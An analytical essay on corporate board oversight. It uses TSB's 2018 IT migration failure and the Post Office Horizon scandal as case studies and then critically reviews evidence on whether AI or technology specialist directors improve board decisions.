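On 10 April, directors rightly asked for an overall assessment of whether TSB had done enough testing, and the executives promised an answer on 18 April, the day of the vote. The board did not wait for that answer before giving up the carve-out, TSB's alternative to the new platform. It did so at the 10 April meeting, when none of the executives had yet certified that their department was ready. TSB could still have delayed the launch to a back-up date in May.

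On 18 April, four of the 12 certificates were still missing. Eight functions that TSB considered essential, including some fraud operations, still had to pass their tests or get a workaround. The board discussed the regulator's concerns and was satisfied that TSB had dealt with them. It made its approval conditional on resolving the outstanding issues listed in the papers, which did not include the fault that did the most damage to online banking.

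### The harm and the fines

TSB transferred the data correctly, but many customers could not access it. When the website and app failed, people telephoned, and those who could not get through queued at branches, where systems were also running slowly. City A.M.'s *TSB IT meltdown* reported that two million customers lost access to online banking. ITPro's *TSB’s IT disaster pinned on ‘big bang’ approach to migration* (2019) reported that fraudsters exploited the confusion and that their attacks peaked at 70 times the usual level.

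The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) records 225,492 complaints in just under a year and £32.7 million in redress. TSB did not return to normal until 10 December 2018, more than seven months after the launch.

The two regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in December 2022. The Bank of England said the total would have been £69.5 million without a 30 per cent discount for settling. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer at the time, £81,620.

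### Reading the papers

The main paper for the vote on 18 April was dated 14 April and was 972 pages long. A director who spends four hours on an average board pack reads a page every 65 seconds. At that pace, the paper would take about 17 and a half hours to read.

TSB left SABIS's letter of 5 April out of the board papers. Directors instead received one paragraph from Abarca, in which he said SABIS had confirmed that it "will have performed its obligations" by the launch, and that he was "satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon".

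They would have learned more from the letter. Some tests were unfinished, and SABIS wrote, "we feel comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern". SABIS also cited assurances from three of its four critical suppliers, with the fourth still to come. All but one of the four assurances came with caveats about unfinished work. TSB never asked for an updated letter once the tests were complete.

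Directors could have questioned Abarca's paragraph without technical knowledge, because "will have performed" is a prediction. Any of them could have asked to see the letter and asked which tests SABIS had finished. They had reason to ask, because an October 2017 report had warned the board that TSB still could not understand the risks in SABIS's services, including those from its 85 subcontractors.

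Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company before he joined TSB in October 2015, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) against him. The regulator fined him for failing to get enough assurance from SABIS, not for favouring his former company. His experience probably helped TSB work with SABIS, but it also gave the board good reason to want a second opinion on whether SABIS was ready.

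### Questions the board did not pursue

TSB's migration required SABIS to build a heavily modified platform for another country, in new data centres and with dozens of British subcontractors. Sabadell had not had to do this in Spain, but it had already moved seven banks to its platform, which made SABIS look like a safe choice. TSB's board heard about most of these differences in late 2015, and a paper that December called it "key" to ensure that TSB, Sabadell and Lloyds could deliver the migration between them. The directors did not discuss how to find out whether the three companies could do so, and the Prudential Regulation Authority found that TSB never made a full formal assessment of SABIS.

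TSB later commissioned the law firm Slaughter and May to investigate. According to ITPro, the firm concluded that the board had not understood how far SABIS's experience differed from what the job required, and would probably have acted differently if it had. According to the regulator's evidence, directors had much of the relevant information but did not follow it up.

TSB's board needed to ask a simpler question about the revised plan of October 2017. A month earlier, consultants had worked out how long staff would take to finish testing every function.

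| | Number of tests | Expected finish |
|---|---|---|
| Consultants' forecast, all tests | Full set | May 2018 |
| Consultants' forecast, reduced set | 38,848 | End of February 2018 |
| TSB's revised plan | 39,278 | End of 2017, with a few areas in January |

TSB was therefore planning to do slightly more than the consultants' reduced set about two months sooner. The plan did not justify its assumptions about faster progress. A director could have asked how many tests the system had passed in the past month and how many it would have to pass each month under the new plan. Testing continued into April, and TSB finished it only by postponing some functions until after the launch.

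Two internal opinions may have reassured the board. The risk function called the plan's assumptions reasonable, but it had relied on watching workshops and reading documents. Internal Audit was satisfied overall but had not tested whether SABIS had the capacity to do the work. Both stated these limits in writing. The regulator found no sign that the board had specifically discussed the assumptions behind the expected improvement.

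According to Slaughter and May, the board also did not discuss in depth the choice to move almost everything in one weekend. Executives favoured this because a staged move would have cost more and split some customers' accounts between two systems, and because they believed Lloyds would resist it. These may have been good reasons, but the directors should have tested them because TSB could not go back to the old system afterwards. A week after the launch, IBM (2018) told the board how another bank had opened a new platform first to the project team, then to staff, and then to selected customers. IBM labelled its views "very early hypotheses", but starting with a small group was not a new idea.

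### Minutes and actions that changed nothing

The December 2015 minutes record the right principle, that the board could not be put in a position where it had given up the carve-out and the migration then stalled or proved unworkable. In April 2018 the board gave up the carve-out while executives were telling it they could not yet recommend going ahead.

The board never turned the principle into a condition that could be tested. It could have decided in 2015 that TSB would not give Lloyds notice until every executive had certified readiness and someone independent had checked the evidence. Keeping to that condition might have meant missing TSB's April date, but the board would have known what it was giving up and why.

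An audit action failed in a similar way. In 2017 Internal Audit found that TSB had no complete, verified design for the new infrastructure, so it could not check whether SABIS was building the right thing. Managers agreed that SABIS would instead keep a database of what it had built. This was a weaker control because a record of what was built cannot show whether it matches the design. Internal Audit closed the action in February 2018 even though the database was incomplete.

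Senior people in the IT department thought this was premature. One wrote in an email, "I'll stay quiet with audit", but urged colleagues to keep pressing for the information. Anyone who checked the list of open actions would have thought the problem was solved, but the people closest to it knew it was not.

### A test that nobody reported upwards

The new platform ran in two data centres at once, so that one could take over if the other failed. TSB had planned to test both together with large numbers of simulated customers. On 28 February 2018 the committee responsible for testing confirmed that plan. SABIS then proposed testing only one centre, because testing both would take cash machines and other live services offline for three or four hours. TSB's IT department agreed informally. Nobody documented the decision or took it to a more senior committee.

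The reasoning was that if one centre could carry the load, two would manage easily. That was sensible about capacity, but it assumed that the centres would work together properly. After the launch, customers sometimes logged in at one centre and faulty settings sent their next request to the other, which had no record of the login. They then saw a message that their session had expired.

The Financial Conduct Authority thinks the full test would probably have found this problem. The Prudential Regulation Authority says only that TSB lost an opportunity to find some of the faults. Paul Pester, the former chief executive, said the decision was kept from him and the rest of the board, and that they would never have gone ahead if they had known about the shortcuts in testing (BBC News' *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*).

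The regulators' findings support Pester on the first point, but the 65-page test report, available the day before the vote, mentioned that the team had used one data centre and added that "live production performance is expected to be better". Department heads received a two-page summary at 5.19pm on 17 April and relied on it for their certificates, but it did not explicitly mention the single data centre.

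By then the risk function, whose job was to challenge the project, had largely stopped doing so. Executives had asked it to finish its oversight by 8 April, partly to avoid distracting staff and partly because there would be no time to deal with new actions. In its final opinion, it supported the launch but acknowledged "limited coverage" of three areas, including the tests of performance under load. A non-executive meeting the head of risk alone that week could have asked what else the team would check if it had more time.

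### TSB's reply, and what a specialist could have caught

TSB (2019) published Slaughter and May's report in full but disagreed with parts of it. The board argued that it had relied on a large amount of objective evidence, including certificates from executives, assurances from suppliers, nine successful dress rehearsals and early launches, and a pilot with more than 1,600 employees. It added that external experts had judged the governance rigorous and that nothing the directors saw suggested disruption on this scale. It said a key cause was that the two data centres had different settings despite identical specifications.

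That list contains less independent evidence than it appears to. Executives relied partly on the IT department's summary when they certified their departments. Abarca's certificate relied on SABIS's letter, which relied on SABIS's suppliers. Until February 2018, each department was supposed to confirm that the tests met its own needs. The IT department then took over confirming what had been tested, and nobody appears to have told the board. The early launches were also less reassuring than TSB implied, since some of those services had suffered outages and recovered slowly.

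TSB's point about the data centres is stronger. A specialist director would probably not have found the faulty settings, which the engineers had missed, and could not have challenged an undocumented decision without hearing about it. A director's best chance of finding out was to ask a question such as "How did the test conditions differ from what customers will use on Monday?" An honest answer might have mentioned that the tests used a single data centre, but the IT department did not regard this as a risk and so might have left it out.

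A specialist would have had a better chance of spotting the problems with SABIS's readiness and the revised plan, because documents showed the weaknesses months or days before the launch. But TSB did have independent advisers, who helped the board to ask the right questions for much of 2016 and again from April 2017, and consultants wrote more than 40 reports. According to Computer Weekly, Slaughter and May criticised the lack of expert external advisers for the project as a whole. A specialist on the board could have put the separate warnings together and would also have had a vote.

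Hindsight makes some of this look more obvious than it was. Large IT projects often run late and launch with workarounds. If the data centres had been set up correctly, the launch might have been difficult but tolerable, and few people would have criticised the board's questions. There were also faults in coding and capacity, so one more test would not have prevented everything. The fairest criticisms concern what the directors could see at the time, such as a plan that assumed, without explanation, that testing would go much faster, and a forward-looking assurance about SABIS.

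### The Post Office in July 2013

Fujitsu's Horizon system recorded the transactions in Post Office branches. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office usually held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible, and it prosecuted hundreds of them. In 2012 the Post Office appointed the forensic accountants Second Sight to look into complaints about the system. In their interim report of 8 July 2013, Second Sight said they had so far found no system-wide problem with the software, but they also described defects that had affected 76 branches.

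On 15 July the barrister Simon Clarke gave the Post Office written advice about Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer whose evidence had supported prosecutions. Clarke concluded that Jenkins had failed to disclose faults he knew about, and that the Post Office had therefore breached its own duty of disclosure to defendants. His conclusions cast doubt on past convictions as well as future cases.

The board met the next day. The general counsel, Susan Crichton, had expected to present a paper on the subject, but she waited outside while the chief executive, Paula Vennells, presented it. Witnesses at the public inquiry into Horizon gave different accounts of why nobody called Crichton in. Directors told the inquiry they had not seen Clarke's advice at the time.

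Escalation was therefore the step that failed most clearly. The advice was only a day old when the board met, so its absence from that meeting's papers proves little, but the failure to bring it to later meetings is much harder to excuse because it concerned whether innocent people had criminal records. Record-keeping was also at risk. In August Clarke had to advise the Post Office again, after hearing that someone had told staff to shred minutes of calls about Horizon.

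The directors could still have asked more about the information they had. A single defect in a single branch could be enough to make a conviction unsafe, so "no system-wide problem" was less reassuring than it sounded. A technology specialist might have pointed out that a limited review cannot prove a system reliable. Any director could have asked whether the Post Office had prosecuted anyone from the 76 branches, and whether its witnesses had known about the defects. Directors could also have asked the chair to bring in Crichton, who was just outside the door.

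Hindsight matters here too, because the High Court did not rule that Horizon had contained significant bugs until 2019, and the Court of Appeal began quashing convictions in large numbers only in 2021. In 2013 the directors had an interim report with a reassuring headline. But they could have asked for legal advice on the cases that depended on Horizon without knowing that it was unreliable.

### What carries over to AI

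Many organisations buy AI much as TSB bought its platform, from a supplier that depends on other suppliers. A hospital's software company, for example, may rely on another developer's model, and the assurance it gives the hospital may only repeat what that developer told it. The board should ask for the developer's original document, as TSB's directors could have asked for SABIS's letter.

TSB's failure was easy to see because customers were locked out within hours and newspapers reported it. AI errors are often more like Horizon's, because each one can look like an isolated case and the person affected may be the only one who suspects the system. If an AI model wrongly flags customers for fraud, each customer has to challenge a system that appears to work for everyone else. A board should therefore want to see complaints and overturned decisions grouped by system, including complaints that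 staff have dismissed as customers' mistakes.

Testing also differs. Once engineers had corrected the settings in TSB's data centres, they could check that logins stayed in the right place, but an AI model can pass a test and still fail on a slightly different case. Permission that expires unless new results support it therefore suits an AI model better than a single decision to go live.

TSB could not return to its old platform after the migration weekend, but an organisation can usually introduce AI more gradually. It can start with a few hundred customers and go back to the old process if the results are poor, provided it has kept the staff to run it.

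## Whether specialist directors change what boards decide

The case for specialist directors depends on comparing boards that have them with boards that do not, because nobody can rerun TSB's migration with a technologist on the board. Researchers can ask whether specialists change how a board behaves, change what it decides, and improve results for the company and its customers.

A specialist director can change how a board behaves without changing what it decides or improving the result. At the energy supplier with the AI customer-service agent, a specialist who asks about the September update has changed the board's behaviour. If the board then keeps staff approval for customers in debt, its decision has changed too. The result improves only if fewer of those customers receive repayment plans they cannot afford, which will not happen if staff approve the agent's replies without reading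 them.

Very little research measures what boards decide, although deciding is their main job. Lowry and colleagues' interviews about cyber security record behaviour as directors and executives remember it, and studies of data breaches and profits measure results.

### How many boards have an AI specialist

*AI Governance*, a 2026 study by Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood for the index provider MSCI, examined 1,120 large and medium-sized companies in developed markets. The share with at least one AI expert on the board rose from 15 per cent in December 2021 to 25 per cent in June 2025. Only 14 per cent had an expert who met all five of the study's criteria, up from 8 per cent.

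| Criterion | What the director needs |
|---|---|
| Expertise | Professional experience or an advanced degree in AI, according to their published biography |
| Independence | No ties to management or to a controlling shareholder |
| Motivation | At least $150,000 of the company's shares, or a company policy that directors should own shares |
| Bandwidth | Seats on no more than three boards |
| Empowerment | A leading role on the board, or a seat on a committee for audit, pay, governance, nominations or risk |

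In the study, an expert who passes every test counts as "integrated". The tests measure whether experts are in a position to influence the board, but not whether they change its behaviour, decisions or results. Experts failed the empowerment test most often. Few were overcommitted, since most sat on only one board.

In Tufford and colleagues' figures, 14 of the 25 boards with AI experts (56 per cent) had integrated them, slightly more than the 53 per cent at the start of the period. This contradicts their conclusion that most such boards had not. The larger gap is that 75 per cent of boards had no AI expert.

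The count of experts is also uncertain. The study used three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 model to classify whether each director's biography showed real expertise, and combined their answers by vote. Analysts checked 254 biographies by hand and estimated that the model was 97 per cent accurate. But it had classified only about 2.5 per cent of the directors with biographies as experts, so answering "no" every time would have been about as accurate, as with the insurer's fraud model. The study also counted the 21 per cent of directors without a published biography as non-experts.

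Other counts differ widely. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* cites a report that 13 per cent of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had a director with AI expertise. Tufford and colleagues found that about 25 per cent of US boards had an expert who passed all five tests, even though that ought to be a harder standard. Business Chief (2026) cites research by The Conference Board, a business research group, which found that 2.7 per cent of S&P 500 directors disclosed AI expertise. A board comparing itself with others should first check which definition of an expert each count uses.

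### What the criteria miss in the UK

Tufford and colleagues chart the result for 68 UK companies but give no percentage in the text. Their other figures allow a rough estimate for companies outside the US. If 25 per cent of the 465 US companies had an integrated expert, about 116 of the 157 such companies worldwide were in the US. That leaves about 41 of the 655 companies in other countries, or about 6 per cent. The UK share could be well above or below that, and each UK company changes it by about 1.5 percentage points. The bank NatWest is the only UK company the study lists as having two or more integrated experts.

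UK boards may score lower on the shareholding test because they follow the UK Corporate Governance Code, under which non-executives' pay should not include share options or other performance-related elements. The code does not stop them buying shares, but a $150,000 holding (about £110,000) would probably cost more than most UK non-executives earn from one board in a year. American companies more often pay directors partly in shares and expect them to keep a minimum holding.

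Investors who discussed the study with MSCI in April 2026 made the same objection about Europe generally and suggested adjusting the test by region. Without that adjustment, two specialists could do the same work on different boards, and only the one on the American board would count as integrated. A specialist at an NHS trust could never pass the test, because a trust has no shares.

The empowerment test also has problems. A specialist on the pay committee passes, but one who chairs only a technology committee apparently does not. Some of the investors pointed out that a committee seat does not prove influence. A board can better judge its own specialist's position by checking whether that director receives the AI papers in time and attends the committee that decides on them.

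### Boards with technical expertise and data breaches

Researchers have looked for specialist directors' effect on results mainly in data breaches, because US companies disclose many of them. The evidence includes a working paper, *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance*; Frank's doctoral thesis at Drexel University, *Board technology expertise and data breaches*; and a journal article about large companies by Li, Krause and Withers (2026), *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise*. In the table, a company-year is one company observed for one year.

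| Study | US companies covered | What counted as expertise | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* | 22,106 company-years, 2010–2021, with 428 breaches | The share of directors with an IT degree | No significant link with total breaches, but fewer phishing, misconfiguration and unauthorised access attacks |
| Frank | 70,606 company-years, 2004–2021, with 1,080 breaches | Technology and cybersecurity committees; directors' backgrounds in technology, security, consulting and the Big Four accounting firms | Most went with more breaches, but cybersecurity committees went with fewer once Frank allowed for lasting differences between companies |
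| Li and colleagues | Fortune 500 companies, 2009–2018 | The chief executive's IT experience; the board's ties to technology companies | Both reduced the risk of a breach in larger companies, compared with smaller ones |

The working paper reports the most encouraging results on specialist directors, but its evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of IT-trained directors is associated with 6 per cent fewer phishing attacks, 5.5 per cent fewer misconfiguration attacks (which exploit wrong security settings) and 7.5 per cent fewer cases of unauthorised access. One standard deviation is only one percentage point, or a tenth of a director on a board of ten, so the estimates imply reductions of 55 to 75 per cent for one whole director. It is hard to believe that a part-time director whose known qualification is an IT degree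 makes that much difference.

The likely explanation is that very few of the boards had such a director. The average share was 0.1 per cent, which, with the standard deviation, implies that only about 200 of the 22,106 company-years included one. Companies in the sample averaged 0.003 phishing attacks a year, so 200 company-years would produce about 0.6 attacks even if the directors made no difference, with a better than even chance of none. In such a small group, standard significance tests can easily make an absence of attacks look like strong evidence.

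Companies choose their directors, so the researchers also tried to correct for that choice, using a Heckman selection model. They predicted which companies would appoint an IT-trained director from how many such directors served on boards in the company's home state and whether that state had a law requiring companies to disclose data breaches, which US states passed at different times. They then added a correction based on these predictions to the main comparison, and the results hardly changed.

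A predictor of this kind, known as an instrument, is convincing only if it affects breaches solely through the choice of directors. Disclosure laws fail that test because they also change how many breaches companies report. Most states already had a law by 2010, so much of the variation must come from the number of IT-trained directors in each state. States with many such directors probably also have many technology companies, whose risk of attack may differ for other reasons. The correction therefore does not establish that the directors prevented breaches.

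The finding that companies with IT-trained directors lost fewer records in breaches partly repeats the finding about how often breaches happened, because the researchers entered zero lost records for every year without a breach.

The paper also has one measure close to a board decision: company spending. Companies with IT-trained directors did not spend more, although the researchers had to use a broad category of overheads as a stand-in for IT spending. These companies' annual reports contained more words about cyber security, but that does not show that their security improved.

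Li and colleagues' findings are harder to apply to a specialist non-executive. A chief executive with IT experience brings expertise to management but does not provide independent oversight, even when the chief executive sits on the board. A tie to a technology company gives the board a useful connection but does not prove that any director could question a CISO. The study's "smaller" companies are still in the Fortune 500, so the results are a poor guide for a medium-sized British company.

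### Why breach counts can mislead

Most of the board committees and director backgrounds in Frank's thesis were associated with more breaches. Frank attributes this to reverse causation, in which breaches lead companies to strengthen their boards. The working paper supports this explanation, because companies tended to add IT-trained directors in the three years after a breach.

Better detection can also make a good specialist look harmful. Suppose a company suffers ten breaches a year, and discovers and discloses four. A new specialist director presses for better monitoring, and the next year the company suffers eight, and discovers and discloses six. Disclosed breaches have risen by 50 per cent, although the true number has fallen by 20 per cent.

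Frank also compared each company with itself over time, to control for lasting differences between companies, such as their industry. In this comparison, companies had fewer breaches when they had a cybersecurity committee, a clearer result than Frank reports for directors' expertise. A committee may help more than a qualification does, because it gives directors regular time to work on the subject.

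But this kind of comparison can exaggerate the benefit. If a company has one breach in six years, sets up a committee and has none in the next six, the committee will seem to have prevented breaches. Frank's sample had about 1.5 breaches per 100 company-years, so an average company has a 91 per cent chance of going six years without a breach, with or without a committee. A company with a past breach is probably at higher risk than average, but it would still often improve by chance. The working paper's finding that breaches fell after companies added IT-trained directors may also exaggerate the benefit, because a company that has just had a breach usually changes much more than its board.

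### Boards with AI knowledge and profits

The most widely repeated figure in favour of AI expertise on boards comes from *Digitally Savvy Boards*, a briefing by Woerner from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research. The centre analysed 2,788 listed US companies with revenues above $1 billion. It classed a board as digitally and AI savvy if at least three directors qualified on the basis of words in their biographies, and 26 per cent of boards met that standard. Their companies' average return on equity (profit as a percentage of the shareholders' money in the business) was 10.9 percentage points above their industry average, while the other companies were 3.8 points below.

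The second figure follows from the first. If 26 per cent of companies are 10.9 points above average, the other 74 per cent must be about 3.8 points below it, so the second figure adds no separate evidence that boards without AI knowledge do badly.

Axios reported that companies with AI-literate directors "outperform their peers by 10.9 percentage points", and Business Chief used the figure similarly. The study compared companies at one point in time and did not follow what happened after an appointment, so it does not show that appointing such a director raises profits. Successful companies can attract directors who know about AI and can also afford more AI. Woerner acknowledged in an interview for *The Secrets of AI Savvy Boards* (Overby, 2025) that the companies with savvy boards were probably larger, and that large companies have more resources for AI.

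Return on equity can also rise without any improvement in the business. A company with £100 million of equity and £10 million of profit earns 10 per cent. If it borrows £50 million at 5 per cent interest to buy back shares, its profit before tax falls to £7.5 million, but its return on equity rises to 15 per cent.

The result also depends on the list of words used to identify digitally savvy boards. In 2019 the centre used 275 words and phrases, classed 24 per cent of boards as digitally savvy, and reported that their companies did about 30 per cent better on several measures. When it used the same list in 2024, 72 per cent of boards qualified and it found no significant link with financial performance. The researchers then wrote a new list with more terms for AI and other recent technologies, and the link reappeared.

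Their explanation is that ordinary digital knowledge had become so common that it no longer gave companies an advantage, while AI knowledge still did. That may be right, but a list of newly fashionable technologies would also pick out fast-growing companies whose directors contributed nothing to that growth. Trying a second list after the first has failed also makes a chance result more likely.

The 2019 MIT study also found that companies with only one or two savvy directors did no better than those with none. One board chair recalled that when the board had two, "they talked mostly to each other". The same doubts about cause apply to this finding, but the study does not support the case for appointing a single specialist.

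### Why decisions are hard to study

The most direct test would be to compare the decisions of boards with and without a specialist. It would need a great many decisions, because boards rarely disagree openly with management. Suppose boards without a specialist disagree on 3.3 per cent of issues, which was the share of split votes in Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's Israeli minutes, and a specialist raises this to 5 per cent. The number of issues a researcher needs in each group is roughly:

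n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.033 and p₂ is 0.05. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The study would need about 2,200 issues from boards with a specialist and 2,200 from boards without one. Departures from the chief executive's proposal were rarer in the Israeli minutes, at 2.5 per cent of decisions, and detecting a rise of half from that level would take about 3,000 issues in each group.

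Even these numbers are too low, because they treat every issue as independent. Some boards are more argumentative than others, so a researcher learns less from 100 issues at one board than from one issue at each of 100 boards. To correct for this, the researcher multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of issues from each board and ρ measures how alike issues from the same board are. With 100 issues a board and a ρ of just 0.02, the sample has to be about three times as large, or roughly 6,600 issues from 66 boards in each group. The study would need uncensored minutes from all 132 boards, compared with the eleven companies in the Israeli study.

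A study of that size could still be wrong. Companies that appoint specialists may already have more independent boards, and a count of disagreements would miss weak papers that executives withdrew before the meeting because of a specialist's questions.

An experiment would avoid some of these problems, but none of the studies above ran one. Researchers could give groups of directors the same AI paper with a serious flaw, add a specialist to half the groups at random, and compare how many groups of each kind approve the proposal. If a specialist raised the chance of catching the flaw from 30 to 70 per cent, about 21 groups of each kind would be enough to detect the difference. Directors in an exercise have no jobs or friendships at stake, so the result would show what a specialist can do under good conditions.

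### The case against a specialist seat

Since the evidence is so limited, boards have to rely largely on arguments about how directors work together. For *Specialist Directors*, Shapira and Nili (2024) gathered data on the boards of large and small US companies and interviewed members of nomination committees, which choose new directors, and the consultants who help them. They found that S&P 500 companies added 199 directors with cyber expertise between 2019 and 2022, but doubted that this was always an improvement.

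Critics' most important objection to specialist directors is that other directors defer to them. Directors who are unsure of a subject tend to accept the view of the colleague who seems to know it best, and may stop examining it themselves, so an expert can make the board worse at overseeing the expert's own subject. One management professor thought this had happened at the energy company Enron, where some directors' financial sophistication encouraged the others to rely on them and the board missed a massive fraud.

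*Board Oversight of AI* (Gesser, Juergens and Regner, 2026), an article by Debevoise & Plimpton lawyers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, adds that the other directors may lose their incentive to learn about AI. It also warns of conflicts of interest, because people with deep AI expertise have often worked in the technology industry and may have investments in AI companies or commercial ties to suppliers.

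A specialist may also become isolated. Shapira and Nili quote a search firm's warning that a director who has only run a company's sustainability programme will probably be sidelined on the board, and the same could happen to a former head of AI. One chief executive they interviewed did not want directors so absorbed in their own field that "they can't see the forest for the trees". If a board meets for 40 hours a year and spends two of them on AI, a specialist who can contribute only on AI has little to offer in the other 38.

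A search consultant told Shapira and Nili that clients sometimes appointed directors to fill a gap in cyber expertise "more for show than actual substance". This is easy to do because companies' published lists of directors' skills follow no common standard. JPMorgan's list showed one director as a technology expert, but the list from General Dynamics, a defence company, did not.

Regulators have also hesitated to push companies towards specialists. In March 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed that companies should disclose whether any director had cyber expertise. It dropped the requirement from the final rules in July 2023, accepting that directors with broad experience of risk and strategy can often oversee cyber security effectively. The decision concerned a rule for all listed companies, so it does not show that expertise is useless to a particular board.

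### How far the objections go

Deference to a specialist director is a danger, but a board without one usually defers to management or the supplier instead. Shapira and Nili address this point, arguing that directors trust a fellow director more readily than an executive or a consultant, so the deference may become stronger. Even so, a specialist non-executive has no bonus that depends on launching the system. The chair can also reduce deference by asking the other directors for their views before the specialist speaks.

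Shapira and Nili also give a good argument for having expertise on the board itself. Overconfident managers are unlikely to seek outside advice that might prove them wrong, but they can't avoid a director who attends every meeting. A specialist who feels responsible for a subject will also return to it when nobody else has a reason to, for example by asking whether anyone has repeated the tests since the last update.

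Careful recruitment deals with most of the other objections. A candidate who has managed a budget and worked outside technology is less likely to be isolated or to stay silent on other subjects. Occasional conflicts are manageable, because the Companies Act requires directors to declare an interest in a proposed transaction and the specialist can leave the room for that item. A candidate with a large shareholding in the company's main AI supplier would have to leave for most of the items that justified the appointment, so the board should choose someone else.

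Finding such a person is the harder problem. Woerner told Overby that the people who know most about AI are mid-career, and that their employers may allow them only one board seat. Their knowledge also dates quickly. Investors at MSCI's discussion thought it mattered more whether the whole board kept learning than what directors knew when they joined.

Training is the alternative, and it reduces deference because every director learns something. Few boards organise it well. Only 17 per cent had an AI education plan, according to a report by the US National Association of Corporate Directors, cited by Axios. A few sessions can teach directors to ask the simpler follow-up questions but probably not to spot a technical flaw in a test, so some boards will still need deeper knowledge.

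Outside advisers can supply specialist expertise for a week at a time, and a board can choose a different adviser for each problem. But an adviser answers only the question in the contract and has no vote. The board still has to connect the warnings in different reports, which TSB's board did not do.

Gesser and colleagues point out that under the law of Delaware, where many US companies are incorporated, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on suitable experts chosen with reasonable care. The UK Companies Act contains no such general protection, so a British director who relies on an adviser still has to show that doing so was reasonable. In a foreword to Tufford and colleagues' study, Glenn Davis of the Council of Institutional Investors, a US investors' group, mentions the middle course of having an independent AI expert report regularly to the board.

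Whether to appoint an AI specialist should depend mainly on how often the board would use the expertise. After two crashes of its 737 Max aircraft, Boeing settled a shareholder lawsuit for $237 million and agreed to appoint a director with expertise in aircraft safety. Gesser and colleagues think very few companies depend on AI as much as Boeing depends on aircraft safety, although they would not discourage a board that finds a good candidate.

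The hypothetical insurer has a reasonable case for a specialist seat, because AI settles its claims, flags possible fraud and affects its accounts, so the subject comes up at most meetings. An organisation that uses AI only to draft emails would get better value from training its directors and paying for occasional advice. If the insurer couldn't find a specialist who was also a good general director, it could give the seat to a generalist and retain an adviser. The board should choose that adviser and receive the reports directly, because an executive who wants a project approved has an interest in which expert is chosen and how the question is worded.
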